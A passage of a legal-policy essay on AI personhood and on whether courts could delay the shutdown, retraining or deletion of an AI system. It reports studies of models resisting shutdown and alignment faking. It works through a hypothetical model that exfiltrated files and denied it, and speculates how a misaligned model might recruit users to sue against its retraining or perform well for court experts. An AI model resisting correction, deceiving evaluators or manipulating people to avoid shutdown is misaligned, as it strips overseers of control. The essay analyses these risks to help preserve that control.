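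The government has a very strong interest in preventing an escape, so the agency should be able to suspend the system first and hold the hearing within days. Judge Dutton would have made Exabit come back to court before shutting off BINA48.

The same three factors lead to a different result for deletion. The private interest is the AI's existence, and no later hearing could correct a mistake. Suspension has already met most of the government's need for safety, so waiting would do it little harm. The hearing should therefore come before deletion, and a judge might well demand clear and convincing evidence. If the government wanted to delete the system as a punishment, *Mathews* would be the wrong test, and the AI would be entitled to something like a criminal trial.

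Alexander and Simon acknowledge that an endless suspension amounts to deletion. They suggest regular reviews in which the government must justify keeping the system off. The government might have to show that no new technique could make the system safe without harming its autonomy, and to spend some money each year looking for one. These reviews would protect the AI, but an agency holding thousands of suspended systems might struggle to justify each suspension every year.

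### The case against AI rights

Bengio and his student Eric Elmoznino set out their objection in *Science* in 2025, and the philosopher Bradford Saad quotes it in a blog post, *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*. They worry that people who see AI systems as conscious will give those systems a goal of self-preservation. A sufficiently intelligent system with that goal would foresee that humans might turn it off, and would try to control them or get rid of them. They warn that if the law also protected such systems' survival, a government that needed to shut some of them down might have few lawful ways to do it. Bengio and Elmoznino compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is already difficult even though nobody argues that "the bombs themselves have a right to be kept viable". They recommend building AI systems that work more like tools and seem less like conscious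 agents.

Alexander and Simon reply that rights might make a system less likely to resist being switched off. In a mathematical model called the off-switch game, a system's willingness to be switched off depends on how much it expects to lose. A credible legal guarantee that someone will restart it lowers that loss. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for economic rights on related grounds. They expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that humans do not share, which would put them in a contest with humans that could turn violent.

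Nobody has shown that such a guarantee would work. The system would have to believe it, and governments change their laws. The guarantee also addresses only deletion, and a system may have other reasons to resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2025), cited by Alexander and Simon, found that some leading models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks. A promise to run a system again later gives it little reason to accept shutdown if it is resisting in order to finish a task now.

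In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose both kinds of personhood. They argue that natural personhood requires a unified, lasting consciousness capable of strong positive and negative experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and would have the wrong kind of consciousness if they were. They also warn that almost any right granted to AI would start a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. They want humans to keep control of AI systems, and developers to build networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

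Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that AI rights "inherently mean loss of control" because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. He repeats the warning that copied AI systems could outvote humans, and he expects them to use whatever rights they have to argue for more. An AI that ran a company would also benefit from the rights companies already have, including the right to spend money on elections. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies, which it says does not include free speech, from the "thick" personhood of human citizens. But American companies do have free-speech rights, so "thin" personhood includes more than this distinction suggests.

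Hoel's general claim is too broad, because prisoners and patients under quarantine have rights and can still be confined. His political argument is stronger. Alexander and Simon rely on rules that voters and legislators could change, and an AI with money and a right to speak could campaign to weaken those rules. Their plan also puts AI persons on the board that reviews suspensions.

In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel writes that when nobody can tell whether a system is conscious, we risk either sacrificing human lives for a system with no interests worth the sacrifice or committing grave wrongs against one that has them. He advises against creating such systems. If one already exists, suspending it is a reasonable response, because this protects people while leaving the system a chance of running again.

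### A system that is dangerous even in storage

Alexander and Simon write that a suspended system poses no risk to others. That is true of a robot with its power off, but less true of an AI stored as a file, which a thief or a sympathetic employee could copy and run elsewhere. The original would still be in storage, so the people guarding it might not notice.

The government could encrypt the file and divide the key among several agencies. If that still wasn't safe enough, Alexander and Simon accept that a court could override the AI's right to exist in order to protect human life. Much would then depend on what the government had to prove. Suppose there were a five per cent chance that someone would steal the model and use it to make a biological weapon. The government could not show by clear and convincing evidence that this would happen, but it might be able to show that the risk was real.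 A legislature that recognised AI persons would need to say whether showing a real risk was enough or whether the government had to prove that the harm would happen.

Bengio's comparison with nuclear weapons fits this case well because the right would force a government to keep something it urgently wanted to destroy. Alexander and Simon concede that their approach may leave "a modicum of risk" from each problem system. Even a small risk might be too much with an extremely capable model.

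Shutting down an AI would be easier to justify while it was escaping. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect who poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. On similar grounds, engineers who found copies of an AI spreading across hacked servers could erase them immediately. If the engineers kept one secure copy, they might not have ended the AI's existence.

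### One person or a million

A developer may be running many copies of the same model when a shutdown order arrives. If the person is the model, the developer could stop all but one copy without affecting the model's existence, and arguably without restricting its liberty very much. If each running copy is a separate person, shutting down a million copies could require a saved state and a hearing for each one.

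Alexander and Simon largely avoid this problem, because they doubt that anything in today's language models has the right kind of lasting identity. They think a robot would be easier to recognise if its own hardware did all its thinking, served no other system and could not be backed up. But the argument that suspension is harmless works best for software that can be saved and restarted. It would work for such a robot only if the hardware survived being switched off, and a developer that damaged the hardware could not restore the robot from a copy.

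Counting each copy as a person would also reward copying. A system that expected a suspension order could start a thousand more copies, each with its own claim to a hearing. A legislature could prevent this by treating all copies of a model as one party with one representative, at least until someone showed that a particular copy had developed differently. Until then, a judge could suspend them all, since the reason for suspecting one copy would usually apply to the rest.

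### Retraining as compulsory treatment

Courts sometimes order psychiatric treatment for a patient who refuses it, and Alexander and Simon suggest that mandatory retraining could be the equivalent for a harmful AI. The closest American precedent is probably *Washington v. Harper* (1990), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a prison to give antipsychotic drugs to a mentally ill inmate against his will if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. A panel of prison staff who were not treating him could decide this without a judge.

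A dangerous AI could easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because retraining that replaced the AI's goals would not obviously benefit the system that had them. Retraining also doesn't wear off the way drugs do. And Alexander and Simon define the right to continuity of existence to include the right to a unified identity "with both integrity and autonomy", which a forced change of values seems to violate.

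Keeping a copy of the original weights is only a limited safeguard. If the developer runs the retrained version and stores the old one for ever, it has arguably replaced one person with another and suspended the first permanently. By Alexander and Simon's own reasoning, permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion. They might answer that the AI remains the same person after retraining, as a patient does after treatment, but then it is unclear why anyone should keep the old copy.

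They suggest distinguishing education from brainwashing, and requiring education where it would work. For example, a system might willingly accept new evidence or instructions and need no forced change to its weights. *Against Coercion* (2026) instead argues that AI systems need a right against any non-consensual interference, because systems that humans force to adopt human values will only fake them and plot a takeover. Such a right would forbid retraining in the cases where it mattered most, and apparently suspension as well. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) think that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to make them safe without mistreating them.

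### A hearing with a persuasive AI

An AI might argue its own case at a hearing better than any lawyer there. Alexander and Simon would let it take part in a virtual space if that was secure. Otherwise it would stay switched off and be represented by an agent, either a human or another AI, which it could choose in advance. A court should not allow it to choose a copy of itself, because the copy would probably share the goals that had caused the alarm.

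The system's own statements would be weak evidence of what it wanted. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes 40 sessions in which AI agents drafted laws, including rules about consent in 35 sessions. Some clauses required an agent's consent before anyone could terminate it, rewrite its values or return it to an earlier state. But most of the rules resembled human ones, and a model from the French company Mistral reproduced the European Union's legal definition of consent almost word for word. The agents may have wanted protection or simply been writing what laws usually contain.

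Training can shape such statements too. *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, accuses Anthropic of teaching its model Claude to believe that it is conscious and entitled to rights. A judge would learn more from studies of the system's internal workings and from how it behaved when it did not know anyone was testing it.

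*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that political rights for AI might forbid deceptive tests and intrusive monitoring. Alexander and Simon leave an AI's privacy for later work, although their plan depends on monitoring. At a criminal trial, a court might have to decide whether reading a system's internal states is like taking a suspect's blood, which police can do with a warrant, or like forcing him to testify, which they cannot do. If the court treated it as testimony, the government could lose its best evidence about systems that are good at lying.

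### When the developer holds the switch

Alexander and Simon discuss limits on governments but not duties between private parties. Private developers make most shutdown decisions, and they don't owe anyone constitutional due process. An AI with legal personhood would therefore have no right under *Mathews* to a hearing before a private developer switched it off.

If a court held that an AI was a natural person in the full sense, the Thirteenth Amendment would presumably stop anyone from owning it. Holding it on a server against its will might be false imprisonment, a tort that private parties can commit. But deleting it might not be murder, since California, for example, defines murder as the killing of a human being or a fetus. A legislature that recognised AI persons would have to revise many such definitions. Until then, a developer could be liable for confining an AI that the developer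 could lawfully delete.

The developer could argue that it was only withdrawing its support, such as the chips and electricity an AI needs. American law rarely makes one private party keep another alive, but parents must feed their children and jailers must feed their prisoners. A developer that created a system and controlled its only means of survival looks more like a parent or a jailer than a stranger. Alexander and Simon mention a possible right to energy but do not endorse one.

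Recognition could therefore make an emergency harder to handle if developers hesitated to act without an official order. This is a practical form of Bengio's worry, and a statute could mostly solve it. California lets police officers and certain mental health professionals detain a dangerous patient for up to 72 hours. A similar law could let a developer's safety team suspend an AI at once, but require the team to keep the weights and saved state and notify a court within three days.

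### Promises to keep the weights

A developer that has kept an AI's weights can argue that switching it off does no irreparable harm, whatever the AI's legal status. Alexander and Simon report that Anthropic publicly committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gave the models' possible welfare as a reason. Alexander and Simon cite the policy to show that storing weights need not bankrupt a developer, and they mention no similar promise from another company.

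A judge who believed Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights would probably refuse an emergency order against retiring a model. But the promise doesn't clearly cover a model that Anthropic trained, found dangerous in testing and never put to significant use, the sort of system a government might most want to destroy. Preserving the weights also might not be enough to restore a character like one of Seth Brunell's four entities. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors might sell the weights or let them disappear.

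A petitioner could therefore ask the judge to put the promise into an order that names the model and everything needed to restart it. A company that had already announced the policy would find it awkward to object.

Storing an AI's weights is a stronger defence against a request for a temporary order than against an AI person's full claim. A few months in storage do little harm if the system can run again afterwards. But a promise to keep the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will ever run them again, so an AI with a right to continuity of existence could object to a retirement with no end date. It might ask for a regular review at which someone has to explain why it is still switched off, as Alexander and Simon would require of a government.

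## One petition followed from filing to appeal

This section applies the earlier cases to one hypothetical dispute so that they are easier to compare. On 1 June, a developer announces that it will withdraw a model from its users on 11 June and then retrain it. In safety tests, the model had copied files out of its test environment and denied doing so. The developer will keep the old weights in secure storage, so it is suspending the current version rather than deleting it. On 4 June, an advocacy group files a habeas corpus petition for the model in New York, where most of the chimpanzee and elephant rulings come from. It also files an ordinary lawsuit there for the model and two users who talk to it every day. The group wants a judge to forbid both the withdrawal and the retraining.

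### Filing, and the order to show cause

Filing the petition does not stop the developer, which can go ahead on 11 June unless a judge forbids it. The group therefore has a week, which is long enough to get a decision. A Vermont judge refused Seth Brunell's motions on the day he filed them. In the San Francisco stalking case, the *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives a hearing date only four days after the complaint.

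The habeas petition depends on the second of the six questions, whether the model is a legal person. New York's highest court held in Happy's case that the writ protects only humans, and a trial judge has to follow that ruling. She would probably deny the petition without a hearing within a day or two.

She might instead sign an order to show cause, as Justice Jaffe did for Hercules and Leo. Jaffe held her hearing 37 days after signing, and Happy's first hearing came four weeks after the order in that case. On either timetable, the developer would have withdrawn the model before the hearing, so the group needs the judge to add a temporary restraining order (TRO) that applies until then.

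### The temporary restraining order

With a ten-day deadline, this stage matters most. A judge who doubts the group's legal theory can still keep things as they are for a short time. Justice Tuitt did so for Happy without deciding whether an elephant is a person. The judge decides the request on the fifth and sixth questions, irreparable harm and the balance of interests.

The group does badly on both points. The developer is keeping the weights, so it could restart the model if the group won. The two users would lose their conversations in the meantime. A judge might accept that money cannot repair that loss, but would probably not consider it grave. The developer can also give the judge its test results as evidence of the harm a delay would do, whereas the zoo could not tell Tuitt what harm waiting would cause.

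The group's best reply is that a developer who thought the model too dangerous to leave running would not keep offering it for the ten days until 11 June. The developer could say that hospitals and other customers needed notice, or that it had already cut off the model's access to the internet. The judge might still conclude that running the model for another fortnight would not be much worse. A developer that fears a model should suspend it first and announce the suspension afterwards. The group would then have to ask for an order to restart the model, and judges are more reluctant to make a company do something than to make it wait.

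If the judge did grant a TRO, it could last longer than the fourteen days federal courts allow when they act without hearing the other side. *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes a June 2025 TRO that a judge extended with a preliminary injunction in April 2026. In another trademark case, *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ in Sora IP Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports a month-long order. A preliminary injunction followed in February, according to *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

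| Who went to court | What the first order prevented | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Whitmore, for Ronald Simmons | an execution | over 13 months |
| IYO, a technology company | OpenAI's use of the name "io" | about 10 months, then an injunction |
| Nonhuman Rights Project, for Tommy | a move out of New York | almost 5 months |
| Nonhuman Rights Project, for Happy | a move out of New York | about 20 weeks |
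| Cameo, a video company | OpenAI's use of the name "cameo" | set for a month; an injunction came later |
| A woman in San Francisco | the reopening of one ChatGPT account | set for 23 days |
| Seth Brunell | nothing (the judge refused) | no time at all |

The trademark owners had an established kind of right, and the orders only made OpenAI give up a name. The animals' cases are closer to this one, but neither owner had shown an urgent reason to move the animal. A refusal is by far the most likely result here. If the group won, it could expect an order lasting a few weeks, or realistically up to the twenty weeks that Happy's lasted.

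### The preliminary injunction

By this stage both sides have filed evidence, and the judge works through the four factors. When Elon Musk sought a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that such motions "are rarely granted", according to Courthouse News Service's *Federal judge expects Musk-OpenAI lawsuit will go to trial* (2025).

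The first factor, likely success on the merits, turns on the second and fourth questions. If the model is not a person, it has no rights for the developer to violate, and the users' contract probably allows the withdrawal. In federal court, *Winter* would normally end the matter there. Some judges have let serious harm make up for a weak legal claim, and in 1986 Judge Richard Posner put that trade-off into a formula. A judge should grant the injunction if

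P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant),

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning the case and each H is the irreparable harm that side would suffer if the judge's interim decision turned out to be wrong. If the group has a 2 per cent chance, the harm on its side must be more than 49 times the harm on the developer's. An order to keep a risky model in service would almost never pass. An order to store a file might, because storage costs so little.

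The safety tests are relevant to the other three factors. In *Winter*, the appeals court had dismissed the Navy's concerns as speculative and noted that the Navy could return to court if the restrictions caused trouble. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both points. It said that a defendant's predictions about an injunction are almost always speculative, and that if the Navy waited for the damage to appear, "By then it may be too late." A developer would quote that sentence because a system that escapes during the lawsuit may be impossible to recapture.

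But judges trust a company less than they trust the Navy, and the developer may also want to use the model's chips for a newer product. The judge should ask for the full test reports, a sworn statement from whoever ran the tests and, ideally, an outside evaluator's opinion. If the developer offers only a press release, it should lose on this point.

The Navy accepted four of the six restrictions in that case and fought the other two. The developer could similarly agree to an order to keep the weights and oppose everything else. Just promising to keep them may not prevent an injunction. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was dropping the "io" name, but Bloomberg Law reports that the judge questioned its sincerity and issued the injunction anyway.

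A preliminary injunction normally lasts until the trial court finishes the case, which took more than sixteen months for Happy. The group therefore has the most time to gain at this stage, but its chance of winning the injunction is very small.

### The bond and the emergency stay

If keeping the model in service costs the developer $100,000 a day, a thirty-day bond would be $3 million and a six-month bond about $18 million. Few advocacy groups could raise that much. But judges have discretion over the amount, and have sometimes asked non-profit groups for only a token sum. Even a full bond would not cover the worst risk, which is that the model harms other people, because the bond pays only for the developer's losses.

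If the judge refuses a TRO, New York's procedure allows the group to ask an appeals judge for one within days. The group can also ask for protection during a full appeal, which Tommy had but Happy did not.

If the judge rules for the group, the developer needs an emergency stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. Federal courts consider whether the applicant will probably win, whether it faces irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would hurt others, and where the public interest lies. The group had to prove nearly the same four factors, but now the developer has to prove them. An appeals court can act within hours. The sixth question would probably decide the result.

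An ordinary appeal would be much too slow. The appeals court took about six months to rule on the "io" order, and ruled against OpenAI. The Navy won in the Supreme Court, but Lightbody (2019) notes that its exercises were nearly complete by then. A developer that won after a similar wait would have been running the dangerous model the whole time.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that the developer plans to delete the old weights on 11 June. No later judgment could restore them, so the answer to the fifth question now favours the group, provided that there is someone to harm. The users' lawyer could also ask for the weights as evidence, which requires no ruling on personhood. The group's chance of getting some order is therefore several times higher. The order might last for months, but the model would be switched off throughout. The developer could defeat the request only by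 showing that the stored copy was itself dangerous.

Suppose that the developer is only suspending the model, but the group files in Utah, which bans AI personhood. The model's own claim then fails at the second question. The ban makes little difference compared with New York, where the ruling in Happy's case already rules out habeas corpus. A similar ban would matter more in Vermont, where the judge in Brunell's case left personhood open. The two users could still sue over their own loss in any of these states.

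A government order would change the case most, because the developer might then ask for the delay itself. It owns the model, would lose money on a known date and could afford a bond, so it would not need to argue that an AI is a legal person. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments* describes an order of 27 April 2026 that barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law until a court had ruled on the developer xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

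The sixth question would decide such a case. WeChat's users won because the government had little evidence of danger, whereas Congress had more evidence against TikTok, which lost. An agency with records of a model copying its own files out of a test should win, though it might take several weeks. The model's due process claim would add little because it depends on the model being a legal person.

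### What a misaligned system could add

So far, the group has decided for itself. But a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, might foresee that retraining would change those goals and look for people to stop the retraining.

A lawsuit filed the same day as Brunell's motions shows how a chatbot can draw someone into litigation without any plan to do so. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, describes how the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim. Her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. According to Nippon, she gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and went back to court with ChatGPT's help. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, counts about four dozen filings in just over a year. OpenAI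 says Nippon's complaint has no merit.

Bayles suggests that chatbots tend to agree with leading questions, whereas a lawyer has a licence and a reputation to protect. If that tendency was enough to start Dela Torre's lawsuit, a system trying to avoid retraining could probably persuade a devoted user to sue, and she might believe the idea was her own. It could then draft her petition and tell her which court to choose.

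The model could also supply the evidence. If it knew what the group's experts were looking for, it could describe a fear of retraining as often as they asked. It might do more damage by behaving perfectly for a court-appointed expert, because that would cast doubt on the developer's safety tests and weaken the developer on the sixth question, where its case is otherwise strongest. The judge should give more weight to logs recorded before anyone thought of suing.

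She could also ask the petitioners under oath how the model had helped them. She would learn very little from AI drafting alone, because it is now common. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of it in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. It is also hard to detect. One detector flagged between 10 and 98 per cent of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings.

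### Fifty petitions instead of one

AI has made it much easier to go to court without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. The share involving someone without a lawyer was about 11 per cent for two decades, then reached 16.8 per cent by the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran an AI detector on a random sample of complaints, including some by lawyers, and it flagged 18 per cent of those from early 2026. They cannot prove that AI caused the rise, but they found no comparable change in the earlier records.

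The new filings do not seem to be better. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared complaints by people without lawyers and found that the ones that looked AI-written cited more law. Among the cases that had ended, courts had dismissed 61.1 per cent of the AI-flagged group and 53.6 per cent of the others. But Cohen-Sasson notes that more filings can produce more wins even if each filing's chance of success stays the same.

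Suppose that fifty users each ask a different judge to keep the model running, and that each has a 2 per cent chance. That figure is a guess and may well be too high. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 per cent of the time, and most of them had more conventional claims. If the fifty results are independent, the chance that every judge refuses is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one grants an order is about 64 per cent. Thirty-five petitions would give the users an even chance. One order would be enough, because even if it protected only one person's access, the developer would have to keep a copy of the model running.

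The results would not be independent, however, because the judges would be reading similar petitions under similar law, and the developer's lawyers would show each new judge the earlier refusals. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the legal theory is hopeless everywhere, and a 10 per cent chance that it is good enough to persuade one judge in five. Each petition still has a 2 per cent chance on average, but the chance that at least one of the fifty succeeds is only about 10 per cent, because they all fail if the theory is hopeless.

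Petitioners can learn from one another too. Immigrants waiting for decisions on their applications began sharing instructions online for suing the immigration agency without a lawyer, using AI to draft the papers. Many filed in the federal court in Vermont, where cases brought by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Shah and Levy. One guide's author had used Microsoft Copilot and then paid a lawyer $150 to check the draft. If a judge ordered a developer to keep a model running, the next guide would name that judge's court as a place to file.

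Courts can bring similar cases together, but not quickly. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve lawsuits from four counties and paused them until one judge took charge. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for this in November 2025, and he ruled on 3 February 2026, long after a ten-day deadline would have passed. No procedure combines cases from the state courts of Vermont, New York and California. Congress could send all such petitions to one court, as it did with challenges to the TikTok law.

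Rules against repeat filing would not help much either. Maine's rule on restraining orders is meant to stop a lawyer from "shopping around from judge to judge", in the words of a treatise that the Maine Judicial Branch reprints, but fifty strangers who each filed one petition would not break it. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports that in November 2026 a Florida appeals court told a clerk to reject one man's papers unless a lawyer signed them. He had filed more than seventy documents since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. But Cohen-Sasson found that 79 per cent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before.

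The older rule that only a lawyer may represent someone else is more useful. It would dispose of most petitions users filed on the model's behalf, as it helped dispose of Brunell's, but it would not stop users from suing over their own loss.

### Delay without any order

A developer may also wait without a court order. Its lawyers might advise against retraining a model a few days before a hearing, because a judge could see that as an attempt to defeat the case. They might also offer to keep the model running until the hearing if the group drops its request for a temporary restraining order. The Bronx Zoo refused to make such a promise about Happy, but a company worried about its reputation might agree. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users complained, without any lawsuit.

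A voluntary pause would be shorter than a court-ordered one but is much more likely. If the group has a 2 per cent chance of winning an order that lasts twenty weeks, the expected delay is 2.8 days. A 20 per cent chance that the developer voluntarily waits two weeks adds another 2.8 days. A voluntary pause also requires no bond, and no judge weighs the safety tests before it starts.

The developer can limit this delay by deciding before the announcement which steps could wait for a court. Retraining and deletion could usually wait if the model was already switched off. The safety team would need the authority to suspend a model immediately, without first asking the lawyers, if the model had tried to copy itself out of a test.
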